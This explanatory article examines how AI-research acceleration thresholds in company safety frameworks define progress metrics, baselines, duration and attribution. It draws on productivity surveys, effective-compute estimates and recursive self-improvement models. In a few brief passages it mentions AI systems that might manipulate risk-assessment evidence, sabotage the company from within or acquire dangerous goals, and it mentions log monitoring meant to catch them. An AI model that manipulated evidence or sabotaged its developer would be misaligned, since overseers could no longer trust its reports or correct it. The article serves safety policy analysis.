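# What a "2x" speedup in AI research is measured against: progress metrics and baselines in AI safety thresholds

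## What does a "2x" threshold for AI research measure?

Several AI companies have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, one of which is speeding up AI research itself. Some companies define this threshold as a multiple, such as AI progress running twice as fast as normal. The multiple is meaningful only once "progress" and "normal" are defined, and the companies have defined them differently.

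A *safety framework* is a published policy that ties dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first example that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the company must add protections. The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list AI research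 or self-improvement by name. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, which is hard to do for a threshold on the pace of research.

An *acceleration threshold* is a line in a safety framework that a company crosses when AI progress runs some multiple faster than a baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant AI help. One of the thresholds in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) is crossed when AI brings about a generational improvement in a model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024,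 and does so for several months. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) sets a threshold where the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Anthropic's multiple applies to the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities and OpenAI's to the speed of a generational model improvement, so OpenAI's fivefold threshold is not simply stricter than Anthropic's twofold one.

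### Why a company would put a limit on speed

An acceleration threshold concerns how soon models reach all the other capability thresholds, most of which concern something a model could help a person do, such as make a pathogen. Anthropic says it watches AI research first because faster AI research could by itself bring on every other threat in its policy very quickly. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise wrote that the speed of progress matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

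The second part of the worry is a loop, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next, more capable model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each time, people have less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI.

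Some safety work takes a certain amount of calendar time, however fast models improve. If a company needs six months to build and test a new safeguard, its models will have advanced by half a year's worth of progress at the normal pace when the safeguard is ready. At twice the pace, they will have advanced by a full year's worth, and the safeguard may fit a model that nobody uses any more. Anthropic warned investors of a similar problem in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It said AI could speed up its model development beyond its ability to develop, test and put in place suitable safety measures, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

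AI will probably speed up safety work too, and Anthropic intends to use AI to look through its development logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour. But the checkers would then depend on the systems they are checking. Anthropic acknowledges that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers have to allow for the possibility that those systems have manipulated the evidence.

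### What crossing the line triggers

In the simplest design, a company that crosses a threshold must have safeguards ready or stop. According to METR, OpenAI uses two levels. It requires safeguards before deployment at the High level and during development at the Critical level, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic once took a similar approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable.

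Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, and the consequences of crossing the threshold are now less direct. The company separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its own plans for the automated-research threshold include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development work and systematic tests of whether Claude has acquired dangerous goals. It also commits to publishing reports on this work, with at least one outside expert reviewing them.

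Under the 2026 policy, a model counts as "highly capable" once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold, and two of the policy's requirements depend directly on that conclusion. If Anthropic publishes a risk report on such a model with significant redactions, it must give an outside reviewer a fuller version. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Interpreting "double" differently can therefore change whether an outside reviewer gets the fuller report and, when no competitor is close, whether Anthropic must delay its work.

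### The arithmetic of doubling an exponential pace

Many of the quantities that people use to track AI grow by a roughly constant factor each year. Doubling the pace of that growth squares the yearly factor. For example, something that grows 10x a year grows 10 × 10 = 100x in two years. At twice the pace, it would grow 100x in one year, not 20x.

The same fact is simpler to state in terms of *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to grow twofold. Doubling the pace halves the doubling time, whatever the starting rate. For example, going from 10x to 100x a year shortens it from about 3.6 months to about 1.8 months.

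In general, if the baseline growth factor is *g* a year, then *m* times the pace is *g* to the power *m*. Five times a pace of 10x a year is 100,000x a year. The calculation also runs backwards, from an observed growth factor to a multiple:

*m* = log(observed yearly growth) ÷ log(baseline yearly growth)

Under this formula, a rise from 10x to 20x a year gives *m* = log 20 ÷ log 10, or about 1.3. Someone who made the common mistake of counting that rise as a doubling would declare the threshold crossed at a speedup of about 30%.

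Anthropic explains this in a footnote to its threshold. If computing power grows 3x in a year and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, the combined gain is 9x, and doubling that rate of progress would produce a gain of about 81x in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output.

None of this is necessary for a score that rises by a steady number of points a year. If an index gains 10 points a year, twice the pace is 20.

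Progress can also double its pace without continuing to accelerate, in which case it traces a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart. The feedback loop that worries people would bend the line upwards, as the pace rose from two times the baseline to three and then more. Anthropic therefore counts a doubling only if the trend, should it continue, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

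### Four choices behind the multiple

The *acceleration multiplier*, *m* in the formula above, is the pace of AI progress divided by the baseline pace. Measuring it requires choosing a progress metric, a baseline, a minimum duration for the speedup, and a rule for deciding what caused it.

The *progress metric* is the quantity whose growth represents AI progress. One candidate is *effective compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Algorithmic efficiency* is only the second factor, how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance as methods improve. A *model generation* is a step from one major model to its successor, such as OpenAI's step from o1 to o3. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, or standard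 tests. To measure a speedup with an index, analysts divide its rate of increase after a chosen date by its rate before, which gives the *slope ratio*. The *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Productivity uplift*, how much more a researcher produces with AI tools than without them, often appears beside these metrics, though it measures the research effort and not the resulting progress.

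Doubling means something different for each metric. The first two rows of the table use Anthropic's worked example, and the others use round numbers for illustration.

| Progress metric | If the baseline pace were | Twice that pace would be |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 9x a year | 81x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | 9x a year |
| Model generation | one step every 12 months | one step every 6 months |
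| Benchmark index | 10 points a year | 20 points a year |
| Time horizon | doubling every 6 months | doubling every 3 months |

The rows can give different results for the same company in the same year. Suppose AI help doubles the pace of algorithmic efficiency, from 3x to 9x a year, while computing power keeps growing at 3x. Effective compute then grows 27x a year instead of 9x, which is a speedup of log 27 ÷ log 9, or 1.5x. That meets a 2x threshold on algorithmic efficiency but not one on effective compute. To meet the effective compute threshold with computing power growing as before, algorithms would have to improve 27x a year, three times their old pace.

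The *baseline* is the pace that counts as 1x. A *historical baseline* is the pace observed in specific past years. A *no-AI baseline* is an estimate of what the pace would be now if AI gave researchers no significant help, so nobody can observe it directly. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold used a historical baseline. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the test was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Instead of specific years, the current version uses the fastest extended stretch of progress, which must cover at least three model generations, together with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help.

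Changing the baseline can change whether the threshold has been met. Suppose a metric grew 5x a year on average over a long period and 10x a year in its best stretch, and now grows 30x a year. The multiplier is about 2.1 against the long average, which passes the threshold, but only about 1.5 against the best stretch. Small errors in the baseline matter too. If the old rate could have been either 8x or 10x a year, a current rate of 64x is either exactly double the old pace or about 1.8 times it.

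The third choice is duration, which matters because progress comes unevenly. If a company releases a model every six months, and each release brings half a year's worth of normal progress, its pace looks like 6x the baseline over the month of a release, 3x over a two-month window, and 1x over the full six months. To address this, OpenAI requires a speedup that lasts several months. Anthropic sets no minimum length for the speedup (its three generations describe the baseline) and allows itself to "observe or expect" the doubling, so an expected speedup can count. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The documentation for its newest released model at the time placed that model below the threshold.

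The last element is *attribution*, the judgement that a speedup was caused by AI doing research and not by more money, staff or chips. Without such a rule, a company could cross the threshold by buying more computing power. By Anthropic's own figures, if algorithmic progress stays at 3x a year but computing power grows 27x instead of 3x, the result is again 81x, a doubling with no help from AI. Anthropic therefore requires that automation of research or engineering plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. "Plausibly" and "substantial" are loose terms, and a stricter company could require proof, or require that automation account for most of the doubling.

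Attribution will be the hardest of the four for outsiders to check. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute, according to the Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Readers can dispute the 1.9 figure by choosing a different metric or starting date. The causal claim is harder for them to check because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

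## Should the threshold count researchers' productivity or AI progress?

A company can survey its researchers within days about how much more they produce with AI, while a change in the pace of AI progress takes months to show. This makes productivity uplift a convenient proxy for progress, but the two can differ greatly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated their uplift from a new model at about 4x. In the same document, it estimated that AI help had sped up overall progress by less than 2x.

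### Why extra output brings less extra progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days: five to write code, three to wait for experiments and two to decide what to try next. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days, a speedup of 1.8x. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take five days, so the speedup could not exceed 2x. The steps that have not sped up limit the overall speedup, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

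Some steps in AI research have become much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups. It also reports that its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

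Experiments are harder to speed up than code review. A researcher with a promising idea has to test it on a model large enough for the result to carry over to the company's best models, and that test uses the same computing power whether a person or an AI had the idea.

A simple formula from economics describes the trade-off:

pace = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

*Labour* is the research work that people and their AI tools do together, and *compute* is the computing power available for experiments. Each equals 1 at its normal level. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour affects the speed of research. If *a* is 0.5, adding 1% more labour makes research about 0.5% faster.

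If compute stays at its normal level, it drops out of the formula and the pace is labour to the power *a*. With *a* = 0.5, four times the labour doubles the pace, because the square root of 4 is 2. With *a* = 0.3, four times the labour gives only about 1.5x, and doubling the pace takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times the labour.

The formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. A stricter version removes that assumption:

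pace = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ compute)

Near the normal level, this version behaves just like *a* = 0.5. With compute fixed, however, the pace can approach 2x but never reach it, because half of the sum in the brackets does not shrink no matter how much labour a company adds.

| Labour | Pace if *a* = 0.5 | Pace if *a* = 0.3 | Pace in the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
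| 4x | 2.0x | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.0x | 1.8x |
| 40x | 6.3x | 3.0x | 1.95x |

The columns barely differ at 2x labour, but at 40x, progress has at least doubled in some but not all of them. Measurements from a period of modest AI help therefore provide little evidence about which column is right.

### Can labour replace compute?

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which companies increase their compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and each can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back. The first formula has an elasticity of 1, and the stricter version has one of 0.5.

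*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring compute as raw computing power gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Measuring it as the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for gives an elasticity indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

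Whitfill and Wu advise caution, and their data are limited. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. The true ratio is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

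Cunningham and his co-authors, who work at METR and several universities, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Either method would give a rough value for *a*, the number most needed to turn a productivity figure into a progress figure.

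The formula also leaves out other things that affect the answer:

- Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers' productivity does not directly affect.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so constant effort brings less and less.
- Doubling the speed of every researcher is worth more than hiring twice as many, since a larger team has to divide up work that may not divide well.

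*a* also need not stay constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as limited by the share of tasks that only people can do, which shrinks as models improve. On this account, running more copies of the same model brings diminishing gains, while a better model raises the limit on research.

### The 4x surveys

The 4x figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and its staff had been using since late February. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much output they produced with the model compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, employees had estimated a productivity boost of 50%.

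Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave the geometric mean of the answers as about 4x and noted that they varied widely. Anthropic took the figure seriously but still concluded that the pace of progress had less than doubled. Based on its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, it judged that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x.

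Anthropic did not publish the exponent behind this estimate, but the first formula gives a rough value. If 40x labour brings 2x progress, *a* is about 0.19, and 4x labour brings about 1.3x progress.

Anthropic had other reasons to doubt a doubling. It followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the automated-research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also had to explain a benchmark slope ratio of between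 1.86 and 4.3.

### Redwood Research's reply

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects to both of Anthropic's numbers, the 4x and the 40x. Redwood takes a literal 4x to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools, or to lose them and have every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls this *serial labour acceleration* and thinks 4x is very unlikely. Its own low-confidence guess is about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering.

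"Uplift" can also mean how many more employees would be worth as much as the AI tools, how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or what fraction of the work AI does. The same company could give a very different number for each. Someone may be right that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even though people did some of those tasks only because AI made them quick. Anthropic tried to word its question to exclude such tasks, but published the wording only after Redwood complained about the lack of detail. Anthropic has since conceded that many respondents may not have thought the question through and that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower.

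Redwood's model uses the same kind of formula with *a* = 0.55, so 4x labour makes algorithmic research about 2.15x faster. It then assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which AI help leaves unchanged:

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75x

In Redwood's model, labour would have to speed up about 5.3x to double overall progress, far less than Anthropic's 40x. A 40x labour speedup would make progress more than 5x faster. Redwood also cites a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which doubling progress requires a labour speedup of about 8x.

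Much of the gap comes from the exponent. Redwood thinks values of 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible. With its other assumptions unchanged, the labour gain needed for 2x progress would be about 21x at 0.3 and 3.7x at 0.7. Anthropic's 40x is above that range. Redwood allows that 40x could make sense as a future result of a loosely worded survey, since a survey answer of 40x might correspond to a much smaller real gain.

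The two sides nevertheless agree about the threshold. Redwood's model converts its 1.55x figure into progress about 1.2x as fast as normal, close to the 1.3x implied by Anthropic's figures. A threshold that counted a doubling of reported productivity would have been met in March 2026, when neither organisation believed that the pace of progress had doubled.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people overstate their gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x faster but creating only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

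Even the value figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. Also, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

Productivity is still worth tracking alongside the threshold. A model's effect on progress becomes visible only once the successors it helped build exist, whereas its users notice a change in their own work within weeks. The survey question also compares work with AI to work without it, so it directly addresses how much of the change is due to AI. Redwood ranks uplift among the most relevant things to track, and METR recommends asking managers about value instead of employees about speed. These are good arguments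 for using uplift as an early warning. But an acceleration threshold exists because safeguards may fall behind new models, and that risk depends directly only on the pace of progress, which is the measure Anthropic's policy uses.

### Counting the work that AI does

Companies also publish figures that don't rely on surveys. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8x as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the 8x almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The 80% figure doesn't account for the time people spent describing tasks and checking results.

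OpenAI counts effort. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Including the human's own day, that makes 4.1 days of work per human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, the formula would give 2x progress with *a* = 0.5 and 1.5x with *a* = 0.3.

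But it is probably not worth as much. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. The 3.1 is also an average across people who use agents very differently. The median researcher spent just over $600 a day on running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000. Agents also use some compute that could have gone to experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The assumption of fixed compute may be too generous if more AI labour leaves less compute for testing its ideas.

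In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude needed no human time for that 26%, and people did the other 74% as before, the work would go only about 1.35x as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain in output could be larger, because AI also helps with work it does not lead. Progress would still speed up less than output wherever experiments are the constraint.

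### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues take up the loop itself: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. They ask whether the loop could keep accelerating progress even if a company added no staff and no chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

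- how much faster algorithms improve as research effort grows,
- how much research effort grows as models become more capable,
- how much more capable models become as algorithms improve.

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, from the historical relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

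To estimate how close the loop is, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's 4x figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. A rise from 1x to 4x over those 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% that the loop needs. They consider 4x very likely too high. The figure also describes researchers' output, and labour is only one input to research effort. With *a* = 0.5, a 4x gain in labour doubles research effort, or only about 4% a point.

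The margin is less secure than it looks, because the calculation depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of algorithmic progress of 10x a year instead of 3x. If that were right and research effort had still only tripled each year, the requirement would fall from 15% a point to about 7%, which is below the 9% implied by the survey but still above the 4%. They also expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from one recent model to the next helps researchers far more than such a step did among early models, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

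Their condition, that the loop passes a critical strength, is separate from a doubling of the pace. Better AI tools and growing computing budgets could bring progress to twice its normal speed, where it would stay if the loop were too weak to push it further. The loop could also pass the critical strength while progress was only slightly faster than normal. Anthropic's threshold involves both, since a doubling counts only if the trend seems likely to bring greater acceleration. Measuring a 2x speedup would not settle that second part, which depends on how much each new model adds to the research behind the next one.

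## Can effective compute measure the pace of progress?

From October 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic measured progress by effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). Version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, added a threshold for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Anthropic defined "dramatic" as the "effective training compute of the world's most capable model" growing as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated average growth at about 35x a year, so two years' growth is 35 × 35 = 1,225x, which it rounded to about 1,000x. The rounding lowers the threshold slightly, to about 1.94 years of average growth (log 1,000 ÷ log 35).

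The 35x is a product of three estimates. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up.

| What grows | Growth a year | Share of the 35x pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training the largest models | 4.2x | 40% | Epoch AI's trend estimate |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 2.8x | 29% | published research |
| Post-training enhancements | 3x | 31% | Anthropic's informal estimate |

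Post-training enhancements are improvements a developer makes after the main training run, such as further training on selected examples or software that lets the model use tools. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for their effect, so it counted them in months instead for its testing schedule. They still make up nearly a third of the baseline pace. Twice that pace would be about 550x a year if these enhancements actually contributed 2x a year, and about 3,500x if they contributed 5x.

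### One threshold becomes two

In version 2.0, a model could cross the AI research threshold either by causing this acceleration or by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Either one required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic expected to also need protection against governments, especially if progress accelerated dramatically.

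In version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, Anthropic separated the two, naming the automation of an entry-level researcher AI R&D-4 and the dramatic acceleration AI R&D-5. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. AI R&D-5 required a similar argument and at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states. The split made sense, because an AI could do a junior researcher's job while a shortage of computing power for experiments kept overall progress well below twice its normal pace. It also made the 1,000x figure more important, since the ASL-4 security requirement now depended only on the acceleration threshold.

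Anthropic left the definition, the 35x and the 1,000x unchanged in version 2.1 and in version 2.2 (14 May 2025). Version 2.2 only narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. One reason Anthropic gave was that the main danger at AI R&D-4 is AI systems sabotaging the company from within, rather than theft.

Anthropic could show that a model was below these thresholds without estimating effective compute, by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company would begin testing for the full thresholds only when a model passed that checkpoint.

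### How to estimate effective compute

One method is to estimate each source of growth separately and multiply the estimates, as in the table. This works for long-run averages but is not very informative about a particular model.

The other method starts from performance. A developer trains a series of models with its old methods, using 1, 3, 10 and 30 units of computing power, and draws a curve through their test scores. It then trains a model with new methods on 10 units. If the new model scores as well as the curve predicts for the old methods at 40 units, its effective compute is 40 units, and the new methods give a 4x gain. Anthropic similarly defines a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement equal to training the baseline model with K times the computing power. It planned to measure performance during pre-training, the long first stage of training, on a weighted mix of data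 from areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might later replace the metric.

Effective compute is continuous, so a developer can measure it at any time without waiting for the next release. Anthropic used it to schedule safety tests, requiring full testing again when a model had 4x the effective compute of the last fully tested one. If compute and algorithms together grow at the baseline 11.8x a year (4.2 × 2.8), a developer reaches 4x in just under seven months. At twice that pace, it takes under three and a half months, so the tests become more frequent as progress speeds up.

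Effective compute also allows comparisons across years, because a tenfold gain is defined the same way in 2018 and 2024. By contrast, few tests from 2018 can distinguish between recent models, which would get nearly everything right.

Its third advantage is that a company can project it before a model exists, because the company knows how many chips it has ordered and can test new methods in small experiments. Compute trends have been good predictors in the past. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3×10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Growth of 4x a year from that point gives 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023 and 4×10²⁵ for December 2023. Epoch AI's estimates for the models released in those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, are 2×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵.

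### How firm is the 35x?

The 4.2x for computing power is the best-supported part of the 35x, but even it depends on which models are included in the trend. Epoch AI fitted the trend to models released from about 2018 to May 2024 that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, and gave a 90% confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. It left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because they were so large for their time that they distorted the trend. The table varies the compute estimate and keeps Anthropic's other two factors fixed.

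| Models in the compute trend | Compute growth a year | Baseline pace | Twice the baseline pace | Multiplier if growth is 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 35x | about 1,200x | 1.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 3.3x | 28x | about 770x | 2.1 |
| Largest language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 42x | about 1,800x | 1.8 |
| All notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5x | 80x | about 6,400x | 1.6 |

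Epoch AI thinks the last row mostly reflects language models catching up with other kinds of AI, so it is a poor guide to normal progress at the frontier. The first three rows are all defensible baselines, but a year of 1,000x growth would pass a strict 2x test against one and narrowly fail against the other two.

The growth rate of training compute for top language models has hardly changed since Anthropic chose these numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts it at 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000x in total, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had already found 5.0x. The gap between 5x and 4.2x therefore probably comes from the choice of models.

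But a long average can hide a recent change. Five years of 5x growth followed by one year of 10x average 5.6x a year, which is within the 4x to 6x range of Epoch AI's estimate. A company relying on the average could miss a year in which compute grew much faster than usual.

### The best model may not be the largest

Anthropic's threshold concerned the world's most capable model, while Epoch AI's trend follows the models with the most training compute. Until about 2023 these were often the same models, but that then stopped being true, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown 4.2x a year, the best model would have used about 36 times as much as GPT-4.

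GPT-5 is the clearest case where projecting a model's training compute from earlier models would have been far off. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before, and continuing that trend would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks.

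Suppose the best model's training compute tripled over those two and a half years, and its methods improved at the usual 8.4x a year (2.8 × 3). Its effective compute would then have grown about 13x a year, or 0.7 times the baseline pace, so by this measure AI progress would have slowed down. Benchmark scores indicate that it sped up. Since September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the new training techniques.

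A defender of effective compute could reply that methods did not improve at the usual rate. Anthropic's definition bases effective compute on performance, so a better model has more of it however few chips its developer used. This reply is good in principle, but it depends entirely on the curve that converts scores into compute. Suppose scores rise by 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new model scores 10 points more than its predecessor. Its effective compute is 100 times higher. If the curve flattens to 4 points per tenfold increase at scales nobody has tried, the same 10 points are worth about 316x. Over a year, that would be the difference between 1.3 and 1.6 times the baseline pace. For the most capable models, the developer always has to extrapolate the curve, because training the old design at hundreds of times the scale to check it would be far too expensive. Their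 effective compute is therefore a benchmark score converted at an uncertain rate.

### Reinforcement learning and running models

Around September 2024, developers began using *reinforcement learning* to create "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Before these models, Epoch AI says, most language models had used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The new techniques made tripling the small amount of post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

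Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training budget adds $4 million, or 2% of the total, and improves the model as much as tripling the pre-training budget would. Anthropic defined a K-fold gain by scaling up "training compute", but the size of the improvement depends on which part of the training a developer scales up.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, although it warns that the data are limited and the saving varies by benchmark. If post-training gave a 10x gain in one year instead of the usual 3x, effective compute would grow 4.2 × 2.8 × 10 = 118x, or 1.3 times the baseline pace. People could achieve this gain without help from AI. It would also be hard to repeat, because post-training is no longer cheap once it takes up a large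 share of the budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought spending on post-training could not keep growing rapidly for much more than another year.

The compute used to run models also complicates the measure. A reasoning model usually scores higher if it has longer to work on each question, so its effective training compute depends partly on how much compute testers let it use. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's training compute should then count towards the smaller one's. The 4.2x baseline omits the AlphaGo systems, which Epoch AI treated as untypical partly because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Reinforcement learning on today's language models also uses compute to generate attempts, so a practice that was exceptional in the baseline years is now normal.

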